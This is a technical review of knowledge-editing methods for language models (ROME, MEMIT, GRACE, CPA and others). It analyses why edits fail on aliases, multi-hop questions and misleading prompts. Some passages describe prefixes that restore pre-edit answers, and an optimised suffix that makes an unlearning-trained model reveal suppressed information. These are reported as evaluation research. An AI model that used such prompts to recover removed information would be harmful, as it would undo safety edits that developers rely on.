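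The key's movement is unlikely to explain the whole drop either, because the final token can attend directly to the preceding sentence. Even the unedited model met the success criterion in 40.1% of cases when that sentence mentioned the new object, compared with 1.3% without a preceding sentence. Words linked to the old or new object also received the most attention in their sentence more often than chance would predict. After CoRE edits, the model attended less to words linked to the old object and more to words linked to the new one. CHED therefore measures the combined effect of an edit that only partly takes effect at the name and a competing answer that the final token picks up directly from the preceding sentence.

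Edits can also fail more often when the context comes from a user. In a test with shorter outputs, Park and colleagues presented the sentences linked to the old object as a user's message instead of as plain text before the prompt. MEMIT's success rate fell from 86.5% to 73.9%, and CoRE's fell from 93.8% to 84.9%.

CoRE performed about as well as MEMIT on the other tests. In Llama 3, it scored 34.8% on similar subjects, compared with MEMIT's 34.7%, and its average on general tasks was slightly higher. In Mistral 7B, both scores were slightly lower than MEMIT's. EMMET, a version of ROME for batches of edits, did much better when the surrounding text mentioned the old object, with 78.0% success in Llama 3. But it scored only 14.7% on similar subjects, and the model's average on general tasks fell from 49.9% to 7.4%. SUIT also outperformed its baselines on CHED, although its design doesn't specifically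 address context.

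## Why an edit can miss when the entity goes by another name

A few extra words before "Mark Twain" can change the key vector at "Twain" and weaken an edit. An alias such as "Samuel Clemens" can have a key even further from the original, so the edit's effect on the alias depends on how similar the two names' keys are in the edited layer.

### How several tokens become one entity

A language model builds a separate vector for each name rather than looking both names up in a shared entry. The vector at "Twain" starts from that token and adds information from "Mark" before the MLPs add facts about the novelist, while the vector at "Clemens" starts from a different token and adds information from "Samuel". The two vectors become similar only if the MLPs have learned to add the same facts to both.

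ROME takes its key from partway through this process. As a simple example, let the key at "Twain" be (1, 0, a) and the key at "Clemens" (0, 1, a). The first two components depend on the spelling of each name, and the third represents what the model has added to both. If C is the identity matrix, the share formula gives the alias

share = a² / (1 + a²)

of the edit. That is 20% when a is 0.5, 50% when a is 1 and 80% when a is 2. If a grows with depth, a later edit should reach more aliases. Rephrased prompts favour earlier edits, because the keys of a single name drift apart with depth, so the best layer for aliases may not be the best one for rephrasings.

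Edits carry over more easily to aliases that contain the edited name. After an edit to the musician Prince, the prompt "The sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson" still contains the token "Prince". A token can't attend to later tokens, so the key at "Prince" is the same as in "The sibling of Prince". The edited MLP therefore adds its full change there, and the final token can attend to it even if the MLP adds nothing at "Nelson". "Samuel Clemens" doesn't contain "Mark Twain", so an edit to Mark Twain can't carry over this way. A benchmark with many aliases like Prince's will make edits look more robust to a change of name.

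### Alias scores on RippleEdits

Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits from RippleEdits, each made separately.

| Model and method | Edited name | Alias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 30% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 99% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 98% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 48% | 24% |

ROME's score fell by 43 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 26 in Llama 2 when an alias replaced the entity's original name. The fine-tuning in this comparison changed only one MLP layer, and more than half of the time the model didn't learn the fact even under the original name. Fine-tuning's low alias scores are therefore weak evidence about facts that a model does learn that way.

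The two columns are only roughly comparable. In GPT-2 XL, SAKE, which adjusts activations in the last layer instead of changing weights, scored 45% on the edited name but 70% on aliases. Cao and colleagues also chose the 120 edits for their two-hop questions, not their aliases.

Cohen and colleagues' alias scores on RippleEdits were higher, at 86.8% or more. The difference from ROME's 73% in Llama 2 could be partly because they excluded questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit, which probably removed many aliases it didn't know. They also excluded failed edits, but that can't explain the difference, because 99% of ROME's edits in Llama 2 worked.

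### When the new answer appears everywhere

An earlier comparison, *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), tested edits on zsRE questions with the subject replaced by an alias or synonym. In GPT-J, fine-tuning the layer that ROME edits produced the new answer 73% of the time, compared with 37% for ROME and 28% for MEMIT.

However, the 73% is weak evidence that fine-tuning had connected the two names. The fine-tuned model kept only 13% of its answers about the subject's other attributes, while the ROME model kept 79%. A model that gives the new object in reply to almost any question will also give it when the question contains an alias. The fine-tuned model was also right on only 1.3% of the questions that required it to use the new fact, such as naming the city where someone lived while attending their new university, compared with 51% for the ROME model.

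The name's effect on ROME is clearer in GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model. ROME's accuracy was 99.3% on the edited questions and 95.5% on rephrased ones, but 44.6% on questions with an alias. MEMIT's accuracy also fell far more with an alias (from 77.3% to 31.0%) than with rephrasing (to 71.4%).

*Editing Large Language Models* concludes that ROME, MEMIT and two other editors adapt to one expression for the subject and do not generalise to the concept. But ROME scored 53 to 73% on the RippleEdits aliases, which it could not have done if edits applied only to one string of tokens, unless most of those aliases contained the edited name. The share formula suggests that an edit reaches any name whose key is similar enough to the edited name's key. Names with similar keys need not have the same meaning. For example, a ROME edit to GPT-2 about where cheese comes from can leave the answer for "fromage"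 unchanged and still alter the answers for some particular cheeses.

Results conflict even for in-context editing, which changes no weights and instead puts the new fact into the prompt. It scored 89% on aliases in GPT-J in the 2023 comparison, but 1% in GPT-2 XL and 5% in Llama 2 in Cao and colleagues' tests. The models differ, but a gap this large suggests that alias scores also depend heavily on how the experimenters set up the prompts and scoring.

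### Aliases in UniEdit

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, built a much larger benchmark from Wikidata, with 311,142 edits in 25 subject areas. Its generality score covers aliases together with rephrased, reversed and multi-hop questions, so it is only an indirect measure of how well edits reach other names. The models already scored well above zero before any edit:

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
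|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.0% | 33.0% | 51.8% |
| ROME | 35.8% | 45.3% | 51.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 37.2% | 43.9% | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 49.5% | 57.3% | 69.0% |

ROME's edits to Llama 3.1 brought no improvement, although the edited model recalled 76% of the edited statements themselves. Most editing methods scored lower on questions that combined an alias with other changes than on questions that changed only the name.

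Fine-tuning did best of these three methods, but its training sentences often contain the alias that the test later uses. One is "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics) is a specialized branch of construction engineering", and the matching test question is what geotechnics is a subclass of. Fine-tuning on this sentence trains the model to produce the answer after both names, so the model doesn't have to connect them itself. The scoring is also lenient, since for most questions each token of the answer only has to be among the model's top five predictions.

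### Drugs that go by a name and a formula

A good alias test should check how often an edited model gives the new answer for unrelated entities. Saadi and Wang (2026) did this in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* with drugs, which have several standard names. For example, aspirin is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid in systematic (IUPAC) naming and CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure.

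They edited models to state an invented medical use for a drug under its common name, then asked about the same drug using only its SMILES string. To correct for answers that the edit had made more likely in general, they calculated

specific transfer = success with SMILES − rate of the same answer for unrelated molecules

| Model and method | Common name | SMILES | Unrelated molecules | SMILES and name |
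|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM 14B, ROME | 52.2% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| ChemDFM 14B, fine-tuning | 26.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 17.9% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning | 29.0% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 47.9% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 34.5% | 5.4% | 7.3% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ROME | 44.2% | 21.1% | 8.1% | 40.4% |
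| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 38.3% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 32.1% |

In ChemDFM, a chemistry model, ROME edits seemed to carry over to SMILES strings in 22.1% of cases, but the model gave the invented use almost as often for unrelated molecules. Transfer was statistically reliable in only two of the eight combinations of model and method: ROME in Llama 3.1 (13.0 points) and fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-14B (3.5 points).

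When the prompt contained both the SMILES string and the common name, most of the models gave the new answer nearly as often as with the name alone. So the edit was still in place, but the SMILES string alone had failed to activate it. The main exception is ROME in Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because the long string before the name changed the name's key.

Unedited facts also have this problem. Before any editing, these four models stated a drug's real use correctly 34 to 39% of the time when given its common name, and 1 to 2% of the time when given its SMILES string. An alias test should therefore compare recall of the new fact with recall of the old one, since we shouldn't expect an edit to carry over to a name under which the model couldn't recall the original fact.

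The problem remained even when the model could translate between the names. ChemDFM gave the correct common name for 62 molecules from their SMILES strings. It stated the medical use of 40.3% of these molecules when given the name, but only 3.2% when given the SMILES string. This resembles a two-hop question with the drug as the unnamed bridge entity, and the model may identify the drug too late to look up its use.

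Saadi and Wang also gave the models prompts that paired the SMILES string of one molecule with the name of another. When asked to identify the molecule, ChemDFM followed the name in 85.5% of cases. It also gave the medical use of the named molecule almost as often as when given that name alone (32.3% compared with 38.6%). But when asked whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, it answered correctly for the SMILES string 95.3% of the time. The model had evidently not merged the string and the name into a single entity representation, and drew different facts from each.

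SMILES strings are an extreme kind of alias. They are long, describe a molecule's structure and rarely appear in ordinary prose, so we can't infer from these results how often an edit made using the name "Mark Twain" would also change answers about "Samuel Clemens".

### How deep in the network two names converge

To find the layers where a model's vectors for different names of the same molecule become similar, Saadi and Wang ran short prompts containing each kind of name for 896 molecules. At every layer, they averaged the vectors over the whole prompt and subtracted the mean for that kind of name. They then checked whether a molecule's vector under one kind of name was closest to the same molecule's vector under another. Guessing would be right 0.11% of the time.

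Even at the best layer, matching common names with SMILES strings succeeded for only 0.7 to 2.8% of molecules, depending on the model. Systematic names and SMILES strings, which both describe the molecule's structure, matched more often, at 1.8 to 15.0%. Their best layers ranged from just past the middle of the network to the end.

ROME usually edits much earlier, such as at layer 5 of 32 in Chen and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1. If ordinary aliases converged as late as the chemical ones, an edit at layer 5 should miss most of them. Cao and colleagues also edited Llama 2 at layer 5, yet the ROME edits carried over to 73% of aliases. Either many ordinary aliases have fairly similar keys by that layer, or the edits carry over more easily because some aliases contain the original name.

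Saadi and Wang used activation patching to replace the final-token vector of a SMILES prompt with the one from the matching name prompt. In six of seven models, this made the correct medical use about as probable as it was with the name, or more so. The patch worked best at layers 50 to 83% of the way through the network. But by that depth the final token's vector may already contain the medical use, so the result doesn't show at which layer the representations of the two names would converge.

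None of these experiments compared the keys of two aliases at the layer being edited. An experiment would need to compute the keys for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" at each layer, measure the share of the edit that the alias receives, and check whether that share predicts which edits carry over. Cosine similarity alone might be a poor guide. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) found in tests on CounterFact that raw activations were much worse than a trained mapping at identifying which prompts an edit should cover, although it tested rephrasings and not aliases.

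### Names in other languages

The Arabic or Russian name of a person is also an alias, and usually shares no tokens with the English one. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, studied whether models can use facts across this divide. They trained models from scratch on two languages and inserted 2,048 facts about invented entities, each up to 1,000 times in either language. They then fitted the model's accuracy in language A to the number of times it had seen a fact in A and in B:

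accuracy in A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B

The ratio β_B / β_A measures how much one exposure in B is worth relative to one in A. It averaged 0.9% over both directions for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million weights, and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. For English and Russian, it was 1.9% in the smaller model.

Grammar and script differ between these languages, so the researchers also trained models on two copies of English that were identical except for their token numbers. The word "company", for example, had a different number in each copy. The models learned the copies as separate languages, and facts still didn't carry over between them (−2.6%, effectively zero), even with 7 billion weights (−1.5%).

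Tying more of each token's starting vector to its counterpart's in the other copy raised the ratio, from 8.6% with a fifth of the vector tied to 82.7% with half. When the counterparts started with identical vectors but training could change them separately, the ratio was 78.6%, so a link present at the start can largely survive training.

These results support the view that similar contexts alone don't make a model treat two token sequences as names for the same entity. But the experiments changed every word, not just the name, and tested facts learned in pretraining. English texts often mention Samuel Clemens and Mark Twain together, which could teach a model that they are the same person. Replacing random words with their translations during training raised the English–Arabic ratio only to 2.2%, although such mixed-language text should help in a similar way.

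Variation in an entity's name within a language may matter less for well-established facts. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) used automatic translation into four languages, which sometimes chose a name other than the entity's Wikidata default. The change of name had no significant effect on whether models recalled the fact, although the comparison covered only the names the translation system chose.

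### Teaching a model that two names belong together

A developer can make a separate edit for each known alias. These edits shouldn't cause the problem that Dong and colleagues found with several edits to one name, because they have different keys and the same target answer. But the developer needs a complete list of aliases and must edit all of them again each time the entity changes.

Saadi and Wang tried to teach a model the connection between a drug's SMILES string and its name. They gave one copy of the model both the string and the name, and another copy the string alone. They trained a small set of added weights in the second copy to reproduce the first copy's predictions for generic continuations. The training included no medical facts and none of the test questions.

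Across 389 molecules, the average number of facts ChemDFM recalled from SMILES alone rose from 0.05 to 0.87, out of up to four per molecule. The average was 1.01 when the prompt included the name. Each molecule needed its own set of added weights. The tests covered facts the model had already learned, so it is still unknown whether the new connection would let the model recall a fact under one name after an edit made under the other.

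## What happens to edited facts in multi-step and misleading prompts

An edit can also fail when the prompt uses the entity's ordinary name. A model edited to say that Mark Twain was born in Dublin may do so when asked directly, but still name the wrong river when asked which one runs through his birthplace, or go back to Missouri after a misleading sentence. The edit may have written the fact in the wrong place for these prompts. The old fact may also still be available, because ROME changes a single matrix and not the other weights that helped produce the old answer.

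### One fact at several depths

He et al. compared ROME edits at different depths of GPT-J, including edits at several layers at once. They asked 240 MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second. Before each question, they gave example questions with short answers so that the model would answer without writing out intermediate steps. They also measured the neighbourhood score, which covers similar subjects, on 100 CounterFact records.

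| Edited layers | Edited fact first | Edited fact second | Average | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 50.8% |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5% | 25.3% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
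| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

In the first four rows, early edits do better when the edited fact is the first hop, and late edits do better when it is the second. This fits the order in which models usually resolve the two hops.

Late edits also work poorly on rephrased questions, which hides part of this pattern. To correct for this, He and colleagues divided two-hop accuracy by accuracy on rephrased questions about the edited fact alone. By their figures, moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowers this ratio from 31% to 10% when the edited fact comes first and raises it from 5% to 36% when it comes second. The correction is rough, because the rephrased questions name the edited fact's subject, while the two-hop questions don't when that fact comes second. But the depth of the edit still seems to explain much of the failure, and no single layer works well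 for both positions.

### Six copies of the same fact

Redundant editing, a remedy from He and colleagues, stores the fact in several layers. They ran ROME separately for each chosen layer of the original model, then put all the edited matrices into one model. With six layers edited, average two-hop accuracy rose from 16.1% to 31.6%.

All of this gain came from questions in which the edited fact came second. When it came first, six copies did worse than a single copy at layer 5. When the edited fact came second, editing layers 5 and 20 gave 6.4%, less than editing layer 20 alone. This suggests that the gain from six copies did not come only from having the fact at both an early and a late layer.

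He and colleagues suggest that extra copies help by making it more likely that one of them is both late enough for the second hop and early enough to respond to new wording. Copies can also interfere with one another. ROME computed each copy separately, without accounting for how the edit at layer 5 changes the key that reaches layer 20. Adding the copy at layer 20 to the one at layer 5 lowered accuracy on rephrased questions about these facts from 79.7% to 60.7%.

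The six-layer result may have a simpler explanation, which is that each copy is strong enough to produce the new object by itself, so six together produce it almost regardless of the subject. On CounterFact, the six-layer model preferred the new object for 83% of the prompts about similar subjects. Its text also became very repetitive, with the fluency score falling from 620.9 to 289.8. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model that answers "Spain" to most questions about location will also give the edited answer when asked where the world's tallest building is, without having identified the building.

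Two other results support this explanation. The six copies didn't help when the correct answer was something other than the new object. And when the edited fact was the second hop, the share of correct answers to the first hop alone fell from 74.9% to 50.1%, so the model had become worse at identifying the unnamed subject. The single-layer comparison is therefore better evidence than the success of redundant editing that the right depth matters. A fairer test would compare six copies with a single edit that disturbs similar subjects just as much.

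*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) also concludes that deep layers need editing. It found that models retrieve facts about an unnamed subject from deeper MLPs than facts about a named one. Ordinary edits leave those deeper MLPs unchanged, so the old fact is still there when the second hop begins. IFMET, the editor the paper introduces, changes both shallow and deep MLPs and did much better on multi-hop questions. According to He and colleagues, IFMET makes these edits using multi-hop prompts, which should give the deep edit a key closer to the one an unnamed subject produces.

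### When the new object blocks the next step

An early edit can supply the first hop in time and still lead to a wrong answer. *REACT* (2025) gives the example of an edit that moves the basketball player Luka Doncic to the Lakers. When asked who Doncic plays with, the model may answer "Lakers" instead of naming a teammate.

He and colleagues measured how often this happens by removing the first hop's answer from the model's predictions and recounting the correct answers. After an edit at layer 5, the count rose from 85 to 121, while the unedited model's count rose only from 121 to 125. The edited model had therefore often produced the right final answer but ranked the new object above it. After an edit at layer 20, the count rose only from 28 to 30, so the model had rarely produced the right final answer.

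A late first-hop edit thus seems to fail because of its location, while an early one often fails because it is too strong. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports that unedited GPT-2 XL gave the correct object an average probability of 4.5%, whereas after ROME edits the new object averaged 87%. A high probability is the goal in the one-hop prompt, but it interferes when that object is only an intermediate step.

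Individual failures can be hard to assign to one cause. In an example from *CaKE* (2025), an edit changes the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom, so the answer to a two-hop question should become "London". The model answered "Moscow" after a MEMIT edit and "Birmingham" after an AlphaEdit edit. Birmingham is a British city, so the model may have used the new country and failed at the second step. After both edits, the signal for the bridge entity was weaker than after an edit with CaKE's own method.

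### Reaching the edited subject through another entity

Of the 120 edits Cao and colleagues took from RippleEdits, 73 had two-hop questions that name the edited subject, such as one asking for the profession of Prince's sibling, and 73 had questions that don't name it, such as one asking for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, subject named | GPT-2 XL, subject unnamed | Llama 2 7B, subject named | Llama 2 7B, subject unnamed |
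|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 15% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| ROME | 22% | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| MEMIT | 24% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| New fact in the prompt | 9% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| SAKE | 60% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
| MEGA | 28% | 45% | 7% | 25% |

ROME and MEMIT scored near zero, which is consistent with their edits acting at the name. But putting the new fact into the prompt, which writes nothing at the name, also scored 0%. The models may be poor at identifying Prince and using a new fact about him without writing out the steps. Cao and colleagues didn't report how often the unedited models could answer such questions with the old facts, so it's unclear from the scores alone how much of the failure comes from the write location.

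Like SAKE, Cao and colleagues' own method, MEGA, shifts activations instead of changing weights. Both act at the final token when a prompt seems close enough to the edited fact. Their better scores for unnamed subjects support the idea that a change at the final token depends less on the name. However, the correct answer to these questions is the new object itself, so pushing the model towards that object helps even if the model hasn't resolved the first hop. MEGA also had an advantage because its preparation for each edit included ten prompts about logical implications of the new fact. It scored only 7% in Llama 2 when the question named the subject and the answer was something other than the new object.

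### Prompts that bring back the old answer

Some direct prompts for the edited fact still bring back the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when certain text comes before that prompt. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as US president may go back to Joe Biden if the prompt follows a question about whether Biden is the president.

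They used three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object's name repeated several times, and a question that contains the whole old fact. These are the rates at which Llama 3 8B gave the old answer on their CounterFact prompts:

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |
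| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |

These rates are far higher than we should expect for random prefixes, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already restored the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (an editor that trains a second network to predict the weight change). They didn't use AlphaEdit to choose the prompts, so its high rates show that the prompts also work against an editor they weren't chosen for. Fine-tuning did better here, but it preserved only 34 to 52% of the answers about similar subjects, compared with 83 to 85% for ROME, so it may have kept the new answer partly by giving it too often.

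To find out where the old answer returns, Xie and colleagues copied vectors from the run with a prefix into the run without one. Copying the vector at the subject's last token in early layers made the new answer less probable. Copying the final token's vector in late layers had a larger effect and made the old answer more probable than the new one.

They then converted the vectors at the subject's name into word probabilities. With a prefix, the new object was less probable there in roughly layers 5 to 15, so the edit had a weaker effect, as we would expect when preceding words move the key. But the old object still ranked below the new one at the name, so the old answer must have reached the final token by another route.

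Some attention heads in the late layers helped produce the old object. When Xie and colleagues switched off the heads whose outputs most favoured it, its average probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points across three models and two editing methods. The new object gained only 3 to 14 points and remained less probable than the old one in every case, so these heads are one of several causes.

They also broke down each head's output matrix into separate directions and selected those that most raised the old object's probability. In some heads, a few of these directions together usually decoded to the old object, which is not very surprising given how they were selected. Removing these directions also shifted probability from the old answer to the new one, but less than removing whole heads did.

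This evidence doesn't prove that the heads retrieve the old fact from their own weights, because every prefix concerns the old object, and a head that only copied "Joe Biden" from the prompt would look much the same. In Park and colleagues' results on CHED, a sentence naming an object often made even an unedited model repeat it, which suggests that copying explains part of the effect.

A second experiment by Xie and colleagues makes it less likely that copying is the whole explanation. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to stop giving certain information, then used an automatic search to find a suffix that made the model reveal it again. The search optimised the suffix to recover the answer and didn't start from a text about it. Late heads again carried the missing information, and removing the most important tenth of their directions lowered its probability from 54% to 29%. A surviving old route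 can therefore be a problem for methods other than ROME edits at a subject's name.

The prompt can also contradict the new fact. Cao and colleagues tested one prompt that rejects the new answer and demands another, and a second in which the speakers agree on the old answer. With the first prompt, ROME's success rate fell from 100% to 36% in GPT-2 XL and to 3% in Llama 2. With the second, it fell to 7% and 41%, respectively. When the new fact was in the prompt instead of the weights, success was at most 6%. These scores don't necessarily show a fault in the edit, because a model may also abandon a fact from pretraining when the prompt contradicts it.

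### How much of the old fact survives

*One Mask to Rule Them All* gives more direct evidence that edits leave old facts recoverable. It trains one mask, a pattern of entries to set to zero in an edited matrix, on 3,000 different edits. The training objective favors making the old object more probable than the new one, removing few weights, and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.

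For ROME in GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the edited matrix. On edits not used to train the mask, the old object became more probable than the new one in 82% of cases, and the model's top prediction matched the original in 77%. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, the mask reversed 68 to 82% of unseen edits. Attention in the later layers of the masked models also contributed much less to the new object. Applying the mask while ROME was making new edits reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

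A mask trained without a particular fact couldn't have supplied that fact's old object, so the information must still have been in the model. Results from He et al. also suggest this, since the old answer remained among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases after an edit.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* further concludes that this suppression explains why edits fail to reach related facts. Its experiments don't test this, because they measure answers about the edited facts themselves. He and colleagues' counts also suggest that suppression isn't the full explanation. With the first hop's answer out of the way, an edit at layer 5 led to nearly as many correct two-hop answers as the unedited model gave. A new fact can evidently be used in a second hop even though the old one is still recoverable.

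### When the new object appears in other answers

As the tests of RETS showed, a ROME edit can also make the new object appear in answers about the subject's other attributes. Wang, Tang and colleagues measured this on 1,683 facts in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025). Before editing, GPT-J ranked the correct answer above the new object on 79.7% of questions about the subject's other attributes. This fell to 11.9% after ROME edits and 25.8% after MEMIT edits. The score for similar subjects hardly changed, because those prompts don't contain the edited name.

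Edited models also gave the new object in answers about other entities when the prompt began with the edited sentence, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". ROME edits lowered the score on these prompts from 62.0% to 30.4%. The unedited model also did worse with this sentence than without it, so the edit worsened an existing weakness.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to some attention heads that, at the final token, gave far more weight to the subject's last token after the edit than before. In the most affected heads, larger increases in this attention were associated with a higher probability of the new object (correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 in the two tests). They then replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive middle and upper layers with those of the original model. This reduced the new object's probability by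 54% in one test and 90% in the other, so the excess attention was a cause of the errors.

The remedy, SADR, adds a penalty to ROME's search for a value vector. The penalty applies when a head gives the subject more attention than any head in that layer did before the edit, and it pulls that head back towards its original attention pattern. The edit stays at the same token and layer. In GPT-J, SADR reduced the paraphrase score from 99.6% to 96.4% and raised the score for other attributes from 11.9% to 27.8%, which still left most of the damage in place.

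The developers of RETS have since made a larger improvement without moving the edit away from the name. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, argue that ROME's search finds a shortcut in which the new object o\* follows from the subject s almost regardless of the relation r:

P(o\* | s, r) ≈ P(o\* | s)

Their method, CPA, finds the value vector in two steps. It first searches for a vector at the last token of the relation, in a later layer, that makes the model produce the new object. It then searches for a value vector at the subject's name that leads the model to compute this relation vector. The new object should then depend on what the question asks as well as on the subject. The table shows the scores for other facts about the edited subject:

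| Model | ROME | ROME with CPA | RETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.7% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-J | 52.8% | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% | 92.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.9% | 84.5% | 83.2% |

ROME does much better in GPT-J here than in Wang and colleagues' test, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the questions. But comparing methods within each row shows that writing at the name isn't the main cause. CPA uses the same kind of key and weight change as ROME and differs only in how it chooses the value vector. In three of the four models, CPA protected the subject's other facts about as well or nearly as well as RETS, which writes on the relation. In the fourth, it protected them far better than RETS did. Its scores for similar subjects were also at least as high as ROME's.

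Both steps are necessary. When Liu and colleagues used only the first, which changes the vector at the relation, the score for similar subjects fell to roughly 20 to 35%. The model then gave the new object for other subjects with the same relation. When they used only the ordinary search at the name, the new object again appeared in answers about the subject's other facts.

When Liu and colleagues added CPA, the share of successful edits in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 99.8% to 96.2% with ROME and from 100% to 93.8% with MEMIT. Their main comparison leaves out paraphrases and two-hop questions. Tying a value vector to one relation might stop the new object from blocking a second hop, but the edit might also work less well when a question words that relation differently.

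## Editors that store changes separately and match them by activation

ROME and MEMIT change weights that the model also uses for other inputs, so an edit to one fact can disturb others. Other editors leave the original weights alone and store each change in a separate memory, paired with an activation. When the model processes a new prompt, the editor compares the prompt's activation with the stored ones and applies a change only if its paired activation is close enough.

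These editors apply an edit in full to prompts that match it and not at all to others, whereas a ROME edit affects other keys in proportion to their overlap with the edited key. Unmatched prompts get exactly the original model's answer, and the developer can often undo an edit by deleting its entry. But the comparison has to recognise every prompt that the edit should cover.

### GRACE: a key, a value and a radius

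Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has three parts:

- The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model read the edited prompt.
- The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output.
- The radius ε is the distance from the key within which the entry applies.

Let h be the activation entering the layer for a new prompt, and let entry i have the nearest key. The layer's output is then

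vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and the original output otherwise

In models that generate text, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt. It finds the replacement value by running 100 steps of gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, until the value produces the desired answer.

Before adding an edit, GRACE measures the distance d from the new activation to the nearest existing key. With ε₀ as the initial radius, it then does one of three things:

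1. If d is greater than εᵢ + ε₀, the two regions don't overlap, and GRACE adds a new entry with radius ε₀.
2. If they overlap and both edits have the same answer, GRACE adds no entry and expands the existing radius by ε₀.
3. If they overlap and the answers differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to d/2, which splits the space between the two keys.

Expansion can keep the codebook small. In a T5 model with 60 million weights, 1,000 question-answering edits needed only 137 keys. When Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected false sentences in GPT-2 XL's output, almost every edit had its own answer, so 1,392 edits needed 1,341 keys.

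### Four distances and one radius

Suppose GRACE has stored the prompt "Mark Twain was born in the city of" with the answer "Dublin". The distances below are invented.

| New prompt | Should the edit apply? | Distance from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "The birthplace of Mark Twain is" | Yes | 2.0 |
| Neighbouring entity: "Herman Melville was born in the city of" | No | 2.5 |
| Alias: "Samuel Clemens was born in the city of" | Yes | 3.0 |
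| Unrelated: "The boiling point of water is" | No | 9.0 |

With a radius of 2.2, the edit applies to the paraphrase but not the alias. With a radius of 3.2, it applies to both, but the model also gives Dublin as Melville's birthplace. No radius gets all four right, because it would have to be greater than 3.0 and no greater than 2.5. A single radius works only if every prompt that should match is closer than every prompt that shouldn't.

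Splitting can make this worse. Suppose the radius is 2.2 and a later edit changes Melville's birthplace to Boston. The two keys are 2.5 apart, so their regions overlap, and GRACE reduces both radii to 1.25. The paraphrase about Twain, which is 2.0 from his key, no longer matches his entry.

The developer could store more wordings and names as separate entries, but this creates more conflicts. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) counted these conflicts in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* for an editor that manages its codebook by GRACE's rules. With paraphrases included, 300 edits used 1,554 entries. Applying the rules shrank the radius of 268 entries and caused 301 to be lost.

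### Shared words and shared meaning

Real activations can also put a prompt about the wrong entity closer to the edited prompt than a paraphrase is, as in the invented distances. Rizwan and colleagues sampled edits from CounterFact, each with one paraphrase and one similarly worded prompt about something else. For the edited prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the paraphrase might be "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" and the other prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is". At layer 2, the prompt about the wrong entity was closer to the edited prompt than the paraphrase was in 46% of cases in T5-small, 10% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in Llama 2 7B. This was generally least common in early layers and became more common in the middle ones.

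Rizwan and colleagues call this lexical bias and conclude that shared words dominate the distances. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 at layer 2, where the paraphrase was closer to the edited prompt than the prompt about another entity was about nine times out of ten. Both kinds of prompt had about the same word overlap with the edited prompt (0.31 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1), so meaning, or at least the entity's name, must have had some effect on the distances. But each comparison used only one prompt about another entity. A model in use may receive the same sentence about hundreds of cities, and if even one of those prompts is closer than the paraphrase, no radius can include the paraphrase and exclude all of them.

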